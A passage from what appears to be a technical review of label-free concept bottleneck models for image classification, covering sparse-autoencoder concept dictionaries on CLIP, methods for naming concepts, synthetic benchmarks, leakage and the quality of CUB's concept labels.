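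The training loss favours directions that help reconstruct many activations with few directions active at a time. It has no term for meaning, so a direction may or may not match something a person would recognise.

### Naming directions with CLIP's text encoder

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) turned such a dictionary into a bottleneck called DN-CBM. They trained SAEs on CLIP's image embeddings of CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, and did not use the captions. For the CLIP model with 1,024-entry embeddings, the dictionary has 8,192 directions.

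To name the directions, they embedded the 20,000 most common English words with CLIP's text encoder and gave each direction the word with the highest cosine similarity. Decoding a single active direction produces a vector in CLIP's shared space, so a fitting word should lie nearby. The method therefore needs a CLIP backbone.

The named dictionary then serves as a concept layer for any dataset. Only the final layer is new each time, and no language model has to write a list for the task. These are the accuracies in percent for the larger of the two models in their main comparison:

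| Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 80.2 | 55.1 | 96.2 | 83.1 |
| LF-CBM | 75.4 | 50.6 | 94.6 | 77.4 |
| LaBo | 78.9 | – | 95.7 | 81.2 |
| DN-CBM | 79.5 | 55.1 | 96.0 | 82.1 |

DN-CBM's accuracy is within about a point of the linear probe's on every dataset. This is expected, because an SAE learns to preserve the embedding and this one has many more directions than the embedding has dimensions. The researchers also chose the final layer's sparsity penalty by validation accuracy, and zero was one of the options. As with LaBo, shuffling the concept names would not change any figure in the table.

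Rao and colleagues tested the names separately with a small survey. They drew 15 directions from the smaller model's dictionary, five each with high, intermediate and low similarity to their assigned word, and compared them with nine of CLIP's own neurons, named with CLIP-Dissect. For each direction or neuron, 22 people saw the twelve photographs that activated it most and rated whether the photographs had a common concept and whether the word described that concept.

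The SAE directions scored clearly higher than the neurons on both questions. But ratings fell as similarity fell, and directions in the low group often had no concept that people could recognise. That group represents the 2,000 worst-matched directions, about a quarter of the dictionary, all of which still have a name in the bottleneck.

A second test used SUN Attributes, a set of scene photographs with human labels for 102 attributes. The researchers named the directions from the attribute list, dropped poor matches and compared the active concepts with the labels. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of attributes both predicted and labelled divided by the number that are either. DN-CBM agreed less well with the labels than CLIP's direct similarity between the image and each attribute, scoring 18.3 out of 100 against 22.0. Rao and colleagues point out that they had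 not trained the SAE for this dataset.

The names also depend on the vocabulary. Two directions were both named for bridges, although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the vocabulary gave the directions different names. When the researchers instead removed the word for bridges, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a famous arch bridge and a famous suspension bridge respectively. These changes did not affect the directions or the predictions. But someone who saw "prague" in the explanation for a bridge in Paris might set that direction to zero, which would remove correct evidence for a bridge.

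The best evidence for the names comes from an experiment on Waterbirds, the bird photographs with swapped backgrounds. In the training images, landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water, so the background predicted the class perfectly. Rao and colleagues trained a DN-CBM with five concepts per class. The landbird concepts were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic", and the waterbird concepts were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". They then kept only the concepts that named birds, or only the others:

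| Concepts kept | All test images | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 82.8 | 71.3 | 57.5 |
| The five that name birds | 89.4 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| The other five | 60.8 | 28.5 | 28.8 |

The researchers sorted the concepts by name alone, and accuracy changed as expected from the names. This tests whether the model's decisions depend on the named concepts, which a survey of photographs can't do. The test covers ten concepts, and the useful ones are common kinds of bird, which CLIP recognises well. Rao and colleagues found no fine-grained concepts, such as parts of a bird's body, in their dictionary, which they attribute to the size and content of CC3M. They also expect the dictionary to inherit false associations from CLIP. In one example, the concept "plane" was active for a photograph of an airport terminal.

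### A fixed vocabulary in place of a learned dictionary

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, avoid the naming step by using words as the dictionary. The vocabulary is the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of image captions, after removing near-duplicates. SpLiCE writes each image embedding as a sum of the text embeddings of a few vocabulary entries. In the two-entry example, the three directions would be the embeddings of three words, fixed in advance, and an optimiser would look for the shortest sum that gives (1.2, 1.6).

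The formal problem is to find the list of weights w with the fewest non-zero entries such that

cos(z, Cw) ≥ 1 − ε

where z is the image embedding, the columns of C are the word embeddings and ε is a small tolerance. Because this is hard to solve exactly, SpLiCE penalises the sum of the weights instead, as an SAE does. No weight may be negative, since "minus tiny" has no clear meaning. Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 words per image.

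CLIP places image and text embeddings in different regions, so an image embedding cannot be written directly as a sum of word embeddings. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from images and the average word embedding from words. The method assumes that CLIP combines concepts by adding them. As a rough check, the researchers pasted two pictures into opposite corners of a blank image. The best mixture of the two original embeddings weighted them almost equally (0.48 and 0.45 on ImageNet), but its cosine similarity to the new image's embedding was only 0.76.

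SpLiCE's sums kept most of CLIP's zero-shot accuracy but matched the original embeddings much less closely. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the sums capture the meaningful part of the embedding and omit the rest. Accuracy may also have stayed high because the vocabulary of 15,000 common terms contains many class names. One of their example entries, "tabby cat", is also an ImageNet class.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) says that SpLiCE differs from DN-CBM mainly because it doesn't learn its dictionary. It also describes SpLiCE as mainly a tool for interpreting CLIP, since its weights aren't used to train a classifier. Each SpLiCE direction is a word's embedding, so it can't be mislabelled. A word can still get weight for a poor reason, such as filling a gap that the other words leave.

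Gong and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their bottleneck takes its candidate concepts from an SAE and has multimodal and text-only language models name and filter them, as described earlier. It then discards the SAE's directions and writes each image embedding as a sparse sum of the text embeddings of the names:

image embedding ≈ w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ

The weights w are the concept scores, and only a fixed number of them may be non-zero. A linear layer W classifies the rebuilt embedding, so concept j's contribution to a class's logit is wⱼ times the dot product of cⱼ and W's row for that class.

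The bottleneck also works without training if W is initialized with the embeddings of prompts such as "This is a photo of a cardinal". Gong and colleagues report an average zero-shot accuracy of 69.73% over 11 datasets, against 69.69% for CLIP, with a difference of at most 0.3 points on any one dataset. The sums evidently preserve almost everything that CLIP's classifier uses, although enough random concepts would do the same.

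### How many directions match a word

Naming a direction by its nearest word always produces a name, even when no word is close. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) counted how many directions have a name that passes some basic checks. The word's cosine similarity to the direction had to exceed 0.42 and be at least twice that of the next-best word, and each direction could have only one name.

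They compared three kinds of SAE on CLIP embeddings, each with 6,144 directions. The standard kind uses the penalty λ. A top-k SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of h, which avoids shrinkage but uses the same number of concepts for a plain photograph as for a crowded one. Their hierarchical SAE trains with several values of k at once and adds up the errors, so the few strongest directions must approximate the embedding and weaker ones refine it. The two hierarchical versions differ in how much weight they give to the small values of k.

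The table gives their counts and the share of ImageNet images that a linear classifier labels the same way from the rebuilt embedding as from the original. This share measures how much information the rebuilt embedding keeps.

| SAE | Same prediction | Directions with a valid name |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, λ = 0.001 | 99.5% | 8 |
| Standard, λ = 0.003 | 99.4% | 29 |
| Top-k, k = 256 | 98.7% | 134 |
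| Top-k, k = 64 | 93.0% | 238 |
| Hierarchical, equal weights | 99.5% | 125 |
| Hierarchical, more weight on small k | 98.7% | 140 |

Between 0.1% and 4% of the directions passed. The first and fifth rows matter most for bottlenecks. Their dictionaries preserved the classifier's predictions equally well but had 8 and 125 valid names. A final layer trained on either dictionary would probably reach about the same accuracy.

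The checks are strict, and Zaigrajew and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from the counts. Their vocabulary contains "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so a good direction for blue fails the rule about the next-best word. Without that rule, the second hierarchical SAE has 237 named directions and the top-64 one has 873, which is only a seventh of the dictionary. The cutoff of 0.42 also depends on how the word embeddings are processed. Subtracting a learned offset from them lowered the similarity of well-matched pairs from about 0.5 to about 0.2, although it rarely changed which direction matched a word best.

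The names that passed seem to be good. The direction called "smile" had a similarity of 0.59, and both the photographs and the captions that activated it most were about smiling. But many of the strongest activations came from directions without a valid name. In the second hierarchical SAE, ImageNet validation images activated a direction with a strength above 15 in 21 cases, and the direction had a valid name in only 8 of them. In a top-32 SAE, it had one in 6 of 113 cases. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that the unnamed directions stand for combinations that one word can't describe.

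### Treating the name as a hypothesis

De Santis and colleagues call a concept name "only a hypothesis" about what a direction responds to. Their mechanistic CBM (M-CBM) therefore uses the SAE to find and name candidate concepts, has GPT-4.1 label images for each name, and trains a new concept layer on those labels instead of using the SAE's activations as concept scores.

Unlike DN-CBM, the method works with any backbone, since GPT-4.1 chooses the names from photographs. For the CUB birds, the SAE has 512 directions, as many as the backbone has activations, and about eight are active per image. For ImageNet it has 8,192, with about 39 active. De Santis and colleagues remove rarely active directions as long as this barely affects the backbone's predictions. After naming and merging, 278 concepts remain for the birds and 2,648 for ImageNet.

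Labelling every image for every concept would cost too much, so GPT-4.1 labels about 1,000 images per concept, half from those that activate the direction most strongly and half from those that don't activate it. It receives the images in grids of 25, along with the concept's name and a reference grid of the 25 images that activate the direction most. It then marks the concept as present or absent in each image. The new concept layer learns only from these labelled image-concept pairs. The final layer is sparse and linear, as in LF-CBM.

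The researchers compared methods at an NCC of 5, where about five concepts account for 95% of a class score. VLG-CBM had to check every phrase on every image, which removes its labelling shortcut and made ImageNet too expensive. Accuracies are in percent:

| Model | CUB birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67 | 79.37 | 76.15 |
| LF-CBM | 58.08 | 61.44 | 62.20 |
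| DN-CBM, smaller CLIP model | 38.21 | 35.38 | 46.71 |
| DN-CBM, larger CLIP model | 48.12 | 43.92 | 60.23 |
| VLG-CBM, every phrase checked | 69.12 | 64.55 | – |
| M-CBM | 73.70 | 72.75 | 72.18 |

M-CBM did best on all three datasets, though its lead shrank when explanations could be longer. On the bird dataset, it averaged 74.18% over NCC values from 5 to 30, compared with 71.09% for LF-CBM and 72.25% for VLG-CBM.

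DN-CBM runs on CLIP, while the other models run on networks already trained to recognise the classes, so the comparison with it mixes the effect of the backbone with that of the method. LF-CBM uses the same backbones as M-CBM, which makes that comparison fairer, but LF-CBM is a weak baseline on the birds. At an NEC of 5, M-CBM reached 72.54% there, not far above the 68.91% from random directions in the tests by Srivastava and colleagues. On ImageNet the corresponding figures are 71.23% and 41.49%, which is much better evidence that the concept layer contains something that random directions lack.

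De Santis and colleagues also published explanations from several models for the same photographs. For one melanoma, DN-CBM's top two concepts were "magnesium" and "ted", yet it still predicted melanoma, with 17% confidence. M-CBM's top concept described irregular dark blotches with asymmetric borders. The examples come from M-CBM's developers, but they show what nearest-word naming can produce on images far from CLIP's usual material.

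### How good the labels are

The concept layer learns from GPT-4.1's labels, so it can be only as good as they are. On ImageNet it predicted them well, with an average ROC-AUC of 88.90%. That figure measures only agreement with GPT-4.1, so De Santis and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1's labels with human labels for 293 attributes on CUB. The two agreed 65.91% of the time when GPT-4.1 was given only the attribute's name, and 69.46% when it was also given 25 photographs with the attribute. Showing it one image at a time, instead of a grid, raised agreement to 74.00%.

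The CUB labels are noisy, so these figures probably understate GPT-4.1's accuracy. Even so, labels made with M-CBM's method differ from human ones about three times in ten. Labelling costs 14 cents per concept, or about 370 dollars for ImageNet. Labelling ImageNet one image at a time would cost 9,250 dollars and take months.

GPT-4.1 might label images by their resemblance to the reference grid and ignore the name. To test this, the researchers replaced five of the 25 reference photographs with ones that showed a different attribute. GPT-4.1 then wrongly marked 23.2% of images with that other attribute as positive, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negatives. The researchers consider the difference negligible, and it wasn't statistically significant. But the test included only 293 images with the other attribute, too few to rule out a small effect. It also used only correct names, so it doesn't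 show what happens when GPT-4.1 misnames a direction.

A wrong name matters more in M-CBM than in DN-CBM because M-CBM trains a new neuron to match the name. In DN-CBM, a direction for arch bridges named "prague" keeps responding to arch bridges. In M-CBM, GPT-4.1 would label images for "prague", and the new neuron would learn from those labels. The name would then fit the neuron better, but the neuron may no longer detect the useful feature that the SAE found, so bad names can lower accuracy.

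An experiment with a weaker labeller supports this, at least on ImageNet. De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model, which gave vaguer and more repetitive names. After merging, 1,768 ImageNet concepts remained instead of 2,648.

| Dataset | Accuracy, GPT-4.1 | Accuracy, InternVL3.5 | Concept ROC-AUC, GPT-4.1 | Concept ROC-AUC, InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 73.70 | 71.40 | 90.04 | 74.49 |
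| Skin lesions | 72.75 | 67.33 | 80.57 | 74.36 |
| ImageNet | 72.18 | 56.76 | 88.90 | 70.97 |

On the birds, concept prediction became far worse, but accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. The researchers suggest that the smaller datasets are more prone to leakage because less information is enough to separate their classes. Each ROC-AUC is measured against the labelling model's own labels, so part of the drop in concept prediction may come from inconsistent labels from InternVL3.5.

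### Naming only the directions a task needs

When a dictionary has thousands of directions, there are too many names for anyone to check. *AnyBottle* (October 2026) describes a method that first selects a small set of directions for the task and names only those. The method needs a frozen backbone, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a "teacher", which is an ordinary classifier trained on the same backbone.

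The bottleneck grows one concept at a time. In each round, the method fits the teacher's outputs as well as it can with the concepts chosen so far, and the leftover errors form a matrix R. It takes the images with the largest errors and finds regions that mattered to the teacher but not to the bottleneck. Directions that are active in those regions go on a shortlist, and the winner is the one with the highest score:

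s = ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖

where c lists the direction's activations on all images. Suppose there are three images and one class, with leftover errors of 2, 0 and 0. A direction with activations (1, 0, 0) scores 2, and one with activations (1, 1, 1) scores 2 / √3, or about 1.15. The score favours the direction that is active only where the bottleneck fails. On a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, one round added a direction for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws.

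A final training step picks a random cutoff in the order of selection and switches off every concept after it, so that the model learns to predict from the earliest concepts alone. The model can then stop adding concepts as soon as it is confident. In the published examples, it needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence for a gorilla and 14 to reach 95% for a polar bear.

Across six image datasets, the method used 145 concepts on average and came within 0.4 points of the teacher's accuracy. With directions chosen at random from the same dictionary, the bottleneck needed 231 concepts and was 2.1 points behind the teacher. Careful selection therefore mainly reduces the number of concepts needed. Skin lesions were the hardest case. The model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own final accuracy, and DN-CBM came closer to its teacher, using about ten times as many concepts.

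Directions are selected for agreement with the teacher, so the bottleneck also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher recognises golf balls partly by the grass around them, the selected directions will probably include one for grass. If that direction is named correctly, a person could notice and remove it, as Rao and colleagues removed "forest" and "beach".

To name each concept, *AnyBottle* uses an automated agent that proposes a description and then tests it, for example by generating or editing images to see whether a direction responds to colour or shape. This takes too many resources for thousands of directions but is practical for a few dozen. Unlike a search for the nearest word, the agent also checks for counterexamples. The evaluation measured whether the images that most strongly activate a concept resemble one another, and the selected concepts usually did better on this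 than those of earlier methods. The paper leaves human or automated checks of whether the agent's names are correct to future work.

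## Testing finished bottlenecks against known concepts (2025 to 2026)

Checking whether a concept has the right name requires knowing which concepts an image shows. Computer-generated images provide this information, because the program that draws an image also records what is in it. Schmalwasser and colleagues used such images to test concept layers built by several of the methods described so far.

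### Shapes, colours and textures

Each test image shows one object from the synthetic Elements dataset, with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The model has to name the object, and guessing would be right 1 time in 36. The backbone had already learned to recognise these objects in images containing several of them, so its activations contain the information needed for the concepts.

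The researchers then classified the images in two ways from the same concept scores. One was the usual final layer, trained on class labels. The other was a fixed rule that is always right when the concepts are right, for example that a red, striped, square object is a "red striped square". A trained final layer can adapt to wrong concept scores, but the fixed rule can't. All figures are in percent:

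| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Trained final layer | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels with 25% flipped at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP (LF-CBM) | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 (LF-CBM) | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 85 | 100 | 4 |

DINOv3 is a newer image network, used here with a text encoder. All five models look equally good with the trained final layer, but VLG-CBM does little better than guessing with the fixed rule.

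### How 85% and 4% fit together

VLG-CBM had the best concept accuracy of the three models with machine-made labels but by far the worst result with the fixed rule, probably because concept accuracy counts each concept separately, while naming the object requires getting all of its properties right.

Suppose there are four shapes, three colours and three textures, which makes 36 objects and ten concepts. Each image shows three of the ten concepts, so a layer that always answers "absent" is right 70% of the time but gives no information about the object. A layer that gets the texture wrong in every image, for example by labelling a striped square "spotted", makes two errors in ten concepts. Its concept accuracy is 80% even though it never identifies the right object.

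If each of the ten answers were independently wrong 15% of the time, all ten would be right for about 20% of images (0.85¹⁰). An accuracy of 4% suggests that VLG-CBM's errors affected nearly every image. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but had trouble detecting the concepts in general. They attribute the trouble to the difference between the natural photographs it was trained on and geometric shapes on a white background. VLG-CBM may therefore do better on ordinary photographs.

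Concept accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. LF-CBM with CLIP labels got only 56% of the yes-or-no answers right, less than always answering "absent" would get in the invented example, but the fixed rule still reached 54%. A yes-or-no answer depends on each concept's cutoff, while the rule may still work as long as the right colour scores higher than the other colours.

Results from one PCBM in the same study support this explanation. It learned each concept from images of several objects that all shared the concept. Its concept vectors pointed in almost the same directions as the ideal ones (a cosine of 0.97), but its concept accuracy on single objects was only 70%, compared with 99% for the fixed rule.

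Comparing directions is not a reliable test either, because different directions can give nearly the same scores on the images that occur. The directions in the model trained on randomly flipped labels had a cosine of only 0.02 with the ideal directions, although 98% of the model's concept answers were right.

Perfect concept scores also don't guarantee that a model uses them as intended in its final decision. The PCBM trained on true labels made no concept errors, but its trained final layer scored 0.56 on a leakage measure that is zero by definition for the fixed rule.

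### Concepts learned from another dataset

PCBMs often learn their concept vectors from a separate collection of images, such as Broden. To test the effect of this, Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a PCBM on abstract patterns that showed the same concepts, such as stripes, in a different form. It recognised the concepts in 98% of cases on the abstract patterns and 77% on the single objects. The fixed rule reached 21%, while a trained final layer still reached 100%.

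They call this covariate shift, meaning that "striped" has the same definition in both datasets but striped images look different. An existing theorem limits the damage:

error on the task ≤ error on the concept images + d/2 + two further terms

Here d measures how different the two sets of images are to the backbone, and the researchers argue that they can ignore the other two terms when comparing datasets. To estimate d, they train a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart and calculate

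d ≈ 2 × (1 − 2ε)

where ε is that classifier's error rate. If it can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it is wrong 5% of the time, d is 1.8.

The estimate needs no concept labels for the task, so it is one of the few checks here that anyone building a PCBM could run. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 across pairs of the four Elements image sets and above 0.85 for CUB and Broden. However, CUB and Broden allow only four pairings, two of which pair a dataset with itself. The theorem's upper limit on the error is also loose, at 90% or more when d is 1.8, so the estimate is better for ranking concept datasets than for predicting how accurate a concept layer will be.

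### Random errors and systematic errors

Label-free methods avoid this shift by training the concept layer on the task's own images, but their labels come from a model that makes mistakes. In the Elements test, randomly flipping a quarter of the true labels did almost no harm, while CLIP's mistakes did a lot, because they depend on the image and random flips don't.

For the usual linear concept layer, training settles where the average of (score − label) × activation is zero for every entry of the activation. If the true labels replace the machine-made ones, this average changes by

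average of (machine-made label − true label) × activation

The concept layer is therefore best for the true labels only if this quantity is zero, which happens if the labels are right or their errors are unrelated to the activations.

Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a model that reports a boat whenever it sees water. Suppose that 20 of 100 images show a boat on water, 20 show water without a boat, and 60 show neither. The table gives the average label that each kind of image receives:

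| Image | True label | 25% flipped at random | "Boat" for all water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Water, no boat | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The random flips make 25% of the labels wrong, while the water mistake makes only 20% wrong. With random flips, though, images with boats still get higher labels on average than images without them, so a neuron trained on enough images learns to detect boats. With the water mistake, the neuron learns to detect water, and training on more images of the same kind only reinforces this.

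Strictly, the quantity defined above isn't zero for random flips, because they lower the labels of images with the concept and raise the others. This moves the scores from 0 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.75 but doesn't change which images score higher, so the concept layer can still be accurate.

Random label errors can be harmful, and Elements is an easy case because its concepts are simple and common. If only 10 of 1,000 images show a concept, flipping a quarter of the labels leaves about 8 correct "present" labels and about 248 wrong ones. A neuron might not learn the concept from so few correct examples.

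To measure how systematic the label errors are, Schmalwasser and colleagues correlated them with each entry of the activation. The errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO were all significantly correlated with the activations, both on Elements and on the first 50 CUB concepts. Randomly flipped labels showed no more significant correlation than chance would produce. On CUB, some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the human labels used to identify errors.

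The measure is less useful for choosing a labelling model. Its average on Elements was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Grounding DINO therefore ranks first, although VLG-CBM, which uses it, did worst with the fixed rule. Computing the measure also requires the true concept labels, which label-free methods are meant not to need.

### Correcting a label-free model

The fixed rule tests a concept layer without involving people. *Measuring What Matters* uses generated images to test the second promise of CBMs, that people can correct a prediction through its concepts.

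Their program draws cartoon robots of two fictional types, Glorps and Drents. Each robot combines nine body parts, such as a square or round head and pointy or flat feet, in one of 71 colour schemes. The researchers choose the rule that links the parts to the type, so they know which concepts matter and the true value of each. An ordinary network trained on the images was right 88% of the time.

They then replaced a model's uncertain concept scores with the true values. In the first two rows of the table, a standard CBM learned from true concept labels. The last two rows are LF-CBMs. Accuracies are in percent, and guessing would give about 50:

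| Concepts | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Those annotators would list from examples | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| The annotators' list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 60.8 | 57.3 | 53.6 |
| A language model's list | 72.7 | 66.6 | 64.3 | 64.1 |

Correcting their concepts made the label-free models worse. With CLIP's labels, a model would do little better than guessing after a person fixed every uncertain concept.

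The researchers found the cause by rounding each model's own concept scores to 0 or 1. This adds no new information, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The final layer had been relying on the exact size of the scores, which carried information beyond whether a concept was present, and any correction erased it. This problem, called leakage, breaks the ability to correct concepts, which is supposed to justify using a bottleneck. They report the same drop on two real datasets, so the problem isn't limited to cartoon robots.

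The second row shows a different problem. The annotators' list named only the six types of foot that appeared in the training images, while 40% of the test robots had feet of other types. Because a person can't correct a concept that isn't on the list, the model was right on only 77% of those robots even with every listed concept corrected, compared with 92% of the others.

In the benchmark, corrections with systematic errors also helped less than corrections with random errors. A simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections. A language model that was also right about 80% of the time recovered only 11%, because it guessed whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Both results are for the standard CBM with true concept labels.

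A second generator draws Sudoku boards, and the model has to say whether each one is valid. The 27 concepts are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. The models had to be right on 99% of the boards they judged and could pass the rest to a person. With legible digits, the standard CBM judged 79.8% of the boards by itself, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary network. With blurrier digits, each concept became only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. Small concept errors again add up because the answer depends on all the concepts.

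These tests are simpler than real tasks, and the researchers say the absolute accuracies may be too optimistic. CLIP may also label cartoon robots less accurately than photographs. The researchers intend the generators for diagnosing why a model fails rather than for ranking models.

### Deleting the part that a concept names

A common test on real photographs is to hide part of the image. If the "curved beak" score measures the beak, blurring the beak should lower the score more than blurring something else.

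Saralajew and colleagues cite several studies of whether concept predictions depend on the relevant part of the image. Sujin Jeon and colleagues found in 2025 that the concept scores of label-free CBMs keep 87 to 90% of their value after the concept's region is deleted. Naveen Raman and colleagues tested two CBM variants trained on human labels for CUB and found that masking a region changed concept accuracy by at most 3.5 points, whether or not the region was relevant to the concept.

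The 87 to 90% figure suggests that the scores depend little on the region, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how images that lack the concept would score. In the comparison by Kazmierczak and colleagues, CLIP's average score for a bird part was 82% as high on classes that lacked the part as on birds that showed it. If a model's scores behave like this, even a perfect detector's score could keep most of its value after the deletion. Comparing against images that lack the concept, or against deletion of an unrelated region, avoids this problem.

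Saralajew and colleagues made the second comparison in their own test. For each concept, they blurred the body part it names and compared the drop in the concept's score with the drop after blurring a random region. They tested two models with human labels. One was a concept embedding model (CEM), which gives its final layer a learned vector as well as a score for each concept. The other was their own design, which computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels.

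In the patch model, blurring the named part lowered the concept score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.355 more than blurring a random region did. In the CEM, the score fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than for a random region. But blurring the part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a person watching its concept scores would not learn why.

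### Removing a concept from the sum

Another common test removes a concept from the model's calculation without changing the image. If the prediction changes, the concept appears to matter. For most bottlenecks this is true by construction, because each class score is a sum of one term per concept.

Suppose the score for "cardinal" is 0.25, made up of 0.12 from "a red crest", 0.08 from "a thick orange beak" and 0.05 from other concepts, and the second-ranked species scores 0.20. Without the crest term, the cardinal's score falls to 0.13 and the model predicts the other species. If the crest concept were named "yellow wheels" instead, the numbers and the result would be the same. Removing the term shows that the decision depends on that score but gives no evidence about what the score measures.

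Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, make this additive structure the basis of their claim to faithful explanations. Their method, EZPC, learns a matrix A with one column per concept. It multiplies both the image embedding and the embedding of each class name by A, and the class score is the sum

score = Σ (image's value for concept j) × (class's value for concept j)

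They write that the explanations are faithful "by construction" because these terms add up to the score. This is true of the calculation, but it doesn't show that the concept names are accurate. Rotating the concept space replaces each concept with a mixture of many but leaves every class score unchanged, because rotations preserve sums of this kind. The new terms would still add up exactly to the score, but the names would no longer describe them.

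Only a separate part of the training ties the columns to their names. The columns start as CLIP's text embeddings of the concepts, and a penalty keeps them close to those embeddings. A second term, weighted by λ, pushes the class scores to match CLIP's. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, raising λ from 1 to 100 raised accuracy from 0.682 to 0.692, almost equal to CLIP's 0.693. These figures are averages that balance classes seen and not seen in training. But raising λ also caused unrelated concepts to appear among the strongest ones in the explanations.

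Lower values of λ did not remove the problem. With λ = 1, the explanation for a photograph of the sea listed "a hammock", and with λ = 5, the explanation for the cardinal listed "a pack of dholes" (wild dogs). The researchers acknowledge that some concepts reflect the class rather than the image.

They also checked where in the image two concepts respond, using photographs of indigo buntings, which are blue birds. The strongest response to "a blue-gray body" was on the bird in 96.7% of cases, compared with 1.7% for "a red face". This is better evidence than adding up terms because it relates a concept to the picture. But the test covers only one species and two concepts, and a neuron that detects buntings, or blue birds in general, would also pass it.

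Removing concepts is more informative when people choose them by name and predict the effect beforehand. Rao and colleagues tested a model on birds with swapped backgrounds and found that keeping only the concepts that named birds raised accuracy on birds in unusual places, as expected from the names. In the study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, volunteers who chose which concepts to remove also got better results than random deletion. In both cases, wrong names would probably have produced a different result.

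### What CUB's labels can support

Saralajew and colleagues found that CUB's human concept labels are a poor standard for judging a single image, although having such labels makes the dataset seem a natural place to test label-free models.

Saralajew and colleagues compared the usual 112 species-level labels with one worker's labels for each image, and the two agreed on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers were sure of, about 55% of the total, raised agreement only to 84%, so the mismatch isn't mainly due to workers guessing. In about two thirds of the conflicts, the worker had seen a feature that the species label marks as absent, for example because only the males or only some of the birds have it. In the rest, the species label lists a feature that the worker didn't see, such as legs hidden by a branch.

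A model that identified exactly the features the workers saw would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82% on the usual labels. Models trained on human labels have a reported accuracy of about 95%, which they can only reach by recognising the species and inferring features that the image doesn't show.

They also trained classifiers to predict the species from only the workers' labels for each image. The best one was right 37.5% of the time. They treat this as a rough reference, not an upper limit, because the labels are noisy and a model that sees the image can use shades of colour or shape that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Still, a standard CBM and a CEM scored much higher, at 72.6% and 76.9%.

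To find the source of the extra accuracy, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image each concept score could use. They trained several concept layers on the species-level concept labels only, then froze them and trained a simple classifier to predict the species from the scores:

| Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
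| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Most of the species information came from parts of the image outside the local patch. Some of the fall probably has other causes, since the smaller patches needed a different backbone and cut off features such as wing patterns. Training the 33-pixel model on species and concepts together raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%.

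Small patches did not ensure that the model used the right part of the bird. With species-level labels, the strongest patch for concepts about the head lay near the head 80% of the time, but for concepts about the body it lay near the body only 18% of the time. The model often used the head to predict features of the body, wings and tail, because the head is a good clue to the species and every bird of a species has the same labels. With separate labels for each image, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

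The audit did not test any label-free models, and its 37.5% doesn't apply to them directly. For CUB, LF-CBM uses 211 concepts from GPT-3 instead of the 112 standard ones, and its scores are graded. A longer list of labels also allows higher accuracy; Yan and colleagues got 47.4% from 312 human-labelled attributes. But LF-CBM's 74.3% and VLG-CBM's 75.8% are far above either figure, and both models used a backbone that already recognised 76.7% of the birds. Most of their accuracy therefore probably comes from species information in the backbone, and a difference of a few points between two label-free models on CUB is very weak evidence that one has better concepts.

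The audit also affects how to interpret concept accuracy on CUB, because a label-free model's scores may still be correct for the photograph when they differ from the species-level labels. A fairer test would use labels for each image, preferably from several people, and compare birds within a species, as Kazmierczak and colleagues did for visible parts.
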